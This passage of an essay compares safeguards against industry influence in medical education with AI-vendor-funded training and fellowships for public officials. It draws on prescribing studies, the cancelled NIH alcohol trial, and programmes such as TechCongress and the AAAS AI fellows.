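American medicine has had written rules of this kind since 1992, set by the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education, which commissioned the 2008 review by Cervero and He. Under its current standards, in force since January 2022, a drug company may help pay for a course but may not run it. The course provider must decide how to spend the money, sign a written agreement with the company and tell the audience who paid. Anyone who plans or teaches the course must report financial ties from the previous two years, and, with narrow exceptions, company employees can't control the content. Providers may use company money to lower the fee for everybody, but not to pay for the audience's travel or hotel rooms.

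Courses for public officials appear to have no such accreditor. Under one with these rules, OpenAI could not have written and taught a lesson for Mississippi legislators, and the Innovative Future Collective could not have spent vendors' money on flights and hotel rooms for congressional staff.

It is much less clear whether the rules removed bias from medical courses. Kawczak and colleagues (2010) analysed evaluations from 346 courses with about 95,000 participants at one large academic medical centre. Participants reported very little bias, and no more in courses a company had paid for. But people can't reliably spot bias. The Georgetown courses of the 1980s favoured their sponsors mainly through which good results the speakers mentioned, and a listener would need to know the missing results to notice. A better test would compare what speakers say about a sponsor's drug in courses with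 and without company money, or follow the audience's prescriptions afterwards.

The standards also can't make a company fund a subject that doesn't interest it. A provider who wants to teach doctors to take patients off unnecessary drugs may follow every rule and still find no sponsor. For AI, the same problem could produce many accurate courses on how departments can adopt the technology and few on when to refuse it.

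France's Sales Visit Charter of 2004 let sales representatives keep visiting doctors but required them to provide approved product information. Brax and colleagues cite a report by the French National Authority for Health that found the charter ineffective and hard to supervise, which isn't surprising when the visits take place in private.

### How the NIH alcohol trial got around its firewall

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended a large trial of moderate drinking in June 2018 because of how its staff had raised the money. The trial would have assigned about 7,800 people aged 50 or over to one drink a day or none and compared their rates of heart disease. Anheuser-Busch InBev, Heineken, Diageo and other alcohol companies had pledged about $68 million of the expected cost of about $100 million.

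The firewall looked sound on paper. The alcohol companies would pay the Foundation for the NIH, a separate nonprofit that Congress created to raise private money for NIH research. Several companies contributed, and none employed the researchers or had a formal say in the study's design or results. The director of the NIH's alcohol institute had said publicly in 2017 that the results could backfire on the industry.

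In March 2018 the *New York Times* reported that scientists and officials at the institute had courted the companies years earlier, although NIH policy forbids staff to solicit donations. A working group of the NIH director's advisory committee then investigated, and its report shows how the separation failed.

1. From 2013, institute staff and a few chosen outside scientists met repeatedly with the industry, apparently to persuade it to pay for a trial.
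2. These conversations framed the trial as a chance to show that moderate drinking was good for people. The working group thought that staff had intentionally slanted the scientific case in that direction.
3. One of the scientists involved went on to lead the trial. The early contact gave that scientist's team an advantage over anyone else who might have applied for the grant.
4. Some staff hid key facts from colleagues at the institute, so the people who might have objected didn't know about the meetings.
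5. Only then did the companies' money start to move through the foundation.
6. The resulting design was better suited to finding benefits than harms. The trial was too small and too short to detect a rise in cancer, so it could have shown a healthier heart and missed the main reason not to drink.

The NIH suspended enrolment in May, when only about a hundred people had joined, and cancelled the trial a month later. The foundation prevented the companies from paying the scientists directly, but by then people on the research side of the firewall had designed a study the industry wanted to fund, so the companies had no need to interfere with the research.

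A firewall has to be in place before fundraising starts. Someone who won't need the money should choose the question, and the competition to do the work should be open before anyone approaches a donor. Staff who run the programme should not ask for the money, because a person who has spent a year persuading a company to pay knows what the company hopes to get.

### What happened when hospitals and schools cut the contact

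Many American hospitals and medical schools went beyond managing the money and restricted gifts and visits. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied 19 academic medical centres in five states that limited detailing (visits by drug company sales representatives) between 2006 and 2012. They used 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes to compare 2,126 doctors at these centres with 24,593 similar doctors who faced no such limits, before and after each policy began.

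Before the limits, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The limits lowered that share by 1.67 percentage points (confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), a relative fall of almost 9%. Drugs that companies were not promoting gained 0.84 points, from an average of 14.2%.

The type of policy mattered a good deal. Eleven centres restricted gifts, limited the representatives' access to the building and had a way of enforcing the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven, but at only one of the eight centres that lacked one or more of these elements. This count exaggerates the contrast if some centres had too few doctors to show an effect. The centres also chose their own policies, so the strict ones may have been teaching doctors to distrust promotion in other ways too. Even so, Gharbia and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their review of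 painkillers, where marketing restrictions significantly reduced prescribing mainly when they covered at least three kinds of contact.

A rule can't do much if nobody knows about it. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institutions' conflict-of-interest policies.

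Some evidence suggests that a gift ban keeps working after people leave the institution that imposed it. In *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, King, Essick and colleagues studied 14 medical schools that had restricted industry gifts by 2004. They measured how often graduates prescribed three newly marketed psychiatric drugs, none of them a breakthrough, in 2008 and 2009. They compared doctors who had graduated under the restrictions with earlier graduates of the same schools and with doctors from 20 schools that adopted restrictions only in 2008.

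| Share of prescriptions in the class that went to the new drug | Earlier graduates | Later graduates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant, schools with restrictions | 7.4% | 5.9% | −1.5 points |
| Stimulant, comparison schools | 8.3% | 9.1% | +0.8 points |
| Antipsychotic, schools with restrictions | 1.7% | 0.5% | −1.2 points |
| Antipsychotic, comparison schools | 1.2% | 1.4% | +0.2 points |

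After adjustment, the restrictions were associated with lower odds of choosing the new stimulant (odds ratio 0.44) and the antipsychotic (0.25). The odds for the third drug, an antidepressant, were higher (1.54), but not significantly. Longer exposure to the restrictions was associated with larger reductions for the stimulant and the antipsychotic. Many of the 14 schools had acted because of state laws or military rules, which makes it less likely that the policies simply reflected a sceptical faculty. The antipsychotic result is fragile because only 102 doctors prescribed the drug.

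King and Bearman later studied the uptake of two new drugs, each among more than 200,000 doctors. Gift restrictions slowed uptake more than disclosure rules did, according to *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a review that includes their work.

Conflict-of-interest policies seem to have a similar effect in hospital training as in medical school. In *Effects of Conflict-of-Interest Policies in Psychiatry Residency on Antidepressant Prescribing*, Epstein, Asch and Barry (2013) compared 1,652 psychiatrists from 162 residency programmes. Half had finished in 2001, before the policies, and half in 2008. They rated each programme's policy on ten points, including gifts, meals, samples, travel and company support for trainees, and compared how far prescribing fell between the 2001 and 2008 graduates of strict and lenient programmes.

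*Does exposure to conflict of interest policies in psychiatry residency affect antidepressant prescribing?* (Epstein, Busch and colleagues, 2013) compares residency programmes by how strict their policies were. Prescribing of heavily promoted antidepressants fell by 4.3 percentage points more in the strictest programmes than in the most lenient, and by 3.6 points more than in the middle group. For reformulated drugs, such as slow-release versions, the difference was 3.0 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 5.3. The study did not measure whether patients did better or worse.

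The oldest of these studies is the weakest. McMaster University in Ontario restricted contact between sales representatives and its internal medicine residents in 1992, while the University of Toronto had no such policy. McCormick and colleagues surveyed doctors some years after they trained at either university, and Topping assessed the results for a Canadian emergency medicine journal in 2002. McMaster doctors who trained under the policy were less likely than Toronto doctors to find representatives' information useful, with an odds ratio of 0.44. But only 25 doctors who trained under the policy answered, and they did not differ significantly from the 17 who trained at McMaster before it. About 88% of doctors in every group still met representatives in their offices. Topping pointed out that three of the four researchers had ties to drug companies, and doubted that a ban alone teaches doctors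 to deal with the salespeople they will meet throughout their careers.

Not every result favours restriction. Ferguson and colleagues found that internists from residencies with restrictive policies were just as likely as others to see drug company representatives and accept samples. *Antipsychotic prescribing* (Anderson, Huskamp and colleagues, 2015) followed 2,464 psychiatrists at 101 academic medical centres and 11,201 elsewhere from 2008 to 2011. Those at centres that met at least seven of nine recommended standards were only slightly less likely to prescribe heavily promoted antipsychotics than those at centres that never did (relative odds ratio 0.95). They became more likely to prescribe new or reformulated antipsychotics (1.39), though the probability rose by only about one percentage point.

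Anderson's results contradict Larkin's less than they seem to. Larkin and colleagues also found no significant change in two drug classes, one of which was antipsychotics, so the policies may have had little effect on those drugs. A policy can also meet a list of recommendations without being enforced. On balance, strict separation modestly reduces prescribing of promoted drugs, while loose policies usually have no detectable effect.

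Bans also remove a source of useful information, which firewalls are supposed to preserve. Psychiatric News (2017) quotes an editorial in which Colette DeJong, who led the study of sponsored meals, and Adams Dudley warned about restricting contact "without replacing the education about novel drugs that it offers". An office that stops taking vendor-funded fellows faces the same problem.

### How the AI programmes compare

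| Part | AAAS AI fellows, 2023 | Google.org's grant to InnovateUS | Meta's UK fellowship | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled money | Yes; five companies gave about 35% | Other funders exist, but their shares are unclear | No; Meta gives the $1 million | Yes; no funder above 25% |
| No earmarking | No; the money was for AI fellows | No; it supports AI courses and student projects | No; it is for open-source AI | Yes, for two large foundation grants |
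| Independent choice of people | Yes; companies chose neither fellows nor offices | Yes; governments offer the courses to staff | The Alan Turing Institute ran the call; Meta's role is unclear | Yes; fellows and offices choose each other |
| Independent content | Companies say they trained nobody | InnovateUS says yes, but Google's certificates are also on offer | Partly; fellows may use rivals' models | Yes, though fellows visit technology companies |
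| No contact during placement | Unclear | No placement | Unclear; Meta is a partner in the scheme | No company funder to contact |
| Secure renewal | Unclear | Unclear | No; a one-year pilot | Multi-year grants and large reserves |

AAAS's strongest protection was independent selection, but its weakest point was how the programme began. Google and OpenAI told Bordelon that these were the first grants either had made to AAAS, so they began funding AAAS only when it offered to put AI specialists in Congress, which an adviser to one of the companies had suggested. The other 65% of the money included $150,000 from the Horizon Institute, whose own backer had views on AI policy, so it wasn't all disinterested either.

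The AAAS case differs from the alcohol trial in some respects. Craig Mundie worked for neither AAAS nor the government, he described his role openly to a reporter, and nobody has found evidence that he promised the companies anything. But in both cases the firewall governed what happened after the money arrived, and a person close to the industry had already shaped what the money was for. AAAS could have avoided this by asking congressional offices what expertise they lacked and then seeking general funds to provide it. The offices might well have named AI in 2023, but the companies would have had less to do with the choice.

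InnovateUS makes the clearest promise about content. Silverman (2024) writes in *InnovateUS expands free, online AI training for public sector with Google.org support* that InnovateUS keeps "full and sole control" over writing and editing its courses, and that an advisory board of federal, state and local government partners oversees them. That is close to the standard for medical courses. But the promise doesn't change the grant's purpose, which is to provide more AI training, and nobody has compared the courses with ones Google didn't help fund.

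Meta's fellowship has the least separation between funder and government. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) describes Meta as a partner in delivering the pilot. One of the pilot's aims is to build the government's ability to use open-source technology, which Meta supplies. The fellows join a team at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also leads on AI policy, so some of their colleagues may be drafting AI rules.

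Applicants must already work for a UK organisation and hold a contract that outlasts the fellowship. This protects fellows, who have a job to go back to and so less reason to impress Meta. The scheme refunds the employer's salary costs up to £85,000 a year for each fellow. At that rate, Meta's $1 million would pay for roughly eight fellows for a year, before any overheads.

TechCongress, the fellowship Travis Moore founded, went furthest by refusing vendor money. By 2023 it relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. According to its *About Us*, TechCongress now takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, limits each funder to a quarter of its budget, and gives funders no influence over fellows, training or offices. Its published grants are consistent with these rules. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists $450,000 for general support over 40 months from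 2026, after the same amount in 2023. Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2024) lists $250,000 over 24 months. The current Packard grant and the Hewlett grant average about $135,000 and $125,000 a year, each under 5% of what TechCongress spent in 2024.

Neither foundation sells AI, though their money came from the founders of Hewlett-Packard and is arguably still technology money. General support gives them little control over how TechCongress uses it. TechCongress can also afford to lose a funder. ProPublica's *Techcongress Foundation* reports expenses of $2.89 million in 2024, revenue of $4.63 million and assets of $6.26 million, enough for about two years of spending. Reserves of that size reduce the fear of offending a donor more than a promise of independence does.

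The benefit is that the fellows can work on AI. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists AI among the subjects of nine of this year's 15 fellows, including those with Senator Rounds, Senator Mark Warner and the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee. A fellow funded by a vendor would have to stay off most of that work under the Senate's recusal rule.

Fellows can still go on to work in the industry. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* says about a third of fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society or think tanks, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented jobs. Elsewhere, TechCongress says more than two-thirds stay in the "public sector", which matches these figures only if the term includes civil society and think tanks. Fellows must sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, including through their partners' and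 dependents' finances, but this doesn't prevent a company from offering them a job during the fellowship. Banning sponsors from hiring their fellows wouldn't help, because the AI companies aren't sponsors. A waiting period before fellows could join any company affected by bills they worked on would help, but it would also discourage some good applicants.

The programme is also expensive. If the 2024 cohort was about as large as this year's, each fellow cost roughly $190,000, including recruitment, training and administration. Some years ago, TechCongress announced $2.5 million from the Knight Foundation towards about 120 placements. That is about $21,000 each, so others must have paid most of the cost.

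### Making vendors pay without letting them choose

A compulsory levy is another way to use companies' money without giving them a choice of recipient. The FDA, for example, has charged drug companies for reviewing their applications since 1992. A full application now costs more than $4 million whether or not the drug gets approved, and the fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. No company can punish the FDA for an unwelcome decision by withholding its fee.

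Reviews became much faster, as the companies and many patients wanted. But the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the money should achieve, including deadlines for decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. Even if the finding is wrong, the arrangement regularly lets the industry as a whole bargain with its regulator, which is the renewal problem on a larger scale.

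An AI levy could avoid this by having no expiry date and no targets that vendors negotiate. Drug companies get faster decisions for their fees, whereas an AI levy would pay for better-informed officials, who might be less convenient for the vendors. AI companies would probably resist the levy harder at the start, but have less to bargain over afterwards.

One possible model is Italy's levy on drug companies, which charges them 5% of what they spend on promotion and uses the money for independent research and drug information. A similar 10% charge on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia now spend on federal lobbying in a year would cover TechCongress's entire 2024 budget. In the United States, however, a tax on lobbying would invite a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects the right to petition the government.

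A charge on government sales looks safer because officials would owe nobody a favour. The General Services Administration already takes 0.75% of what vendors sell through its main purchasing schedules, to cover the cost of running them. The same rate on the $700 million in state AI contracts that Grant Fergusson found would have raised about $5 million. Vendors would presumably pass some of the charge on to taxpayers through higher prices.

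### Teaching that vendors don't pay for

Independent teaching can change decisions as effectively as commercial teaching. In a trial of 435 doctors in four states, Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai (1983) copied the drug companies' method and sent pharmacists to visit doctors about overused drugs. These doctors prescribed 14% less of the drugs than a comparison group, while doctors who received only printed material by post did not change significantly. Because the personal visits were what persuaded doctors, a public programme for officials would need people who visit them and answer questions, not just a website.

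California has something close to this in the Legislative Academy on AI, which the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) runs for legislative staff. The state legislature established CCST in 1988, but private donors fund the academy. Omidyar Network's *Launching the Legislative Academy on AI to support California policymakers* (2025) lists Omidyar Network and the Kapor Foundation as supporters. CCST's wider AI programme began with seed money from Irwin Jacobs's family fund, which Peter Cowhey, the chair of CCST's board, matched. Omidyar Network did not say how much anyone gave when it announced the academy.

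No AI vendor is among these donors, but several of the fortunes come from technology. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, Jacobs co-founded the chipmaker Qualcomm, and the Kapor Foundation is affiliated with an investment firm that backs start-ups. CCST similarly set up its fellowship for scientists in the legislature with money from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation in 2009, and still depends on foundations and individuals.

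The academy also shows how vendors' associations can take part in a programme they do not fund. Its curriculum includes seminars on bias, jobs and privacy, but also site visits to "innovation hubs" and a showcase of AI applications. In March 2026 CCST held an AI showcase for legislative staff in Sacramento with the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association. According to *CCST AI Innovations Showcase* (2026), the opening presentation covered a database linking foods to diseases and a chatbot that suggests healthier ingredients, both from a food systems research institute. These examples are harmless enough, but staff who spend an afternoon on promising applications learn more about the uses a rule might prevent than about what it might protect.

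Researchers at public laboratories can write the teaching material themselves. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a federal laboratory in California, released *AI in Eight Pages* for state lawmakers. Its researchers wrote the primer and briefed the legislature, but the laboratory's charitable foundation paid, and a nonprofit with ties to business leaders supported the work. Because the primer is published, readers can at least check it for omissions, which they can't do with a conversation at a dinner.

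Full public funding would be the cleanest solution, and it would cost little by government standards. The Office of Technology Assessment employed about 140 people and cost Congress roughly $22 million a year when it closed in 1995. Its experts were permanent, equally available to both parties, and owed nothing to the companies they wrote about. But its funding was not secure. Congress closed the office by leaving it out of one year's budget, over the objections of members who had relied on it. A successor would need funding for several years at a time, or a levy that continues without an annual vote, if its staff are to tell Congress things it doesn't want to hear.
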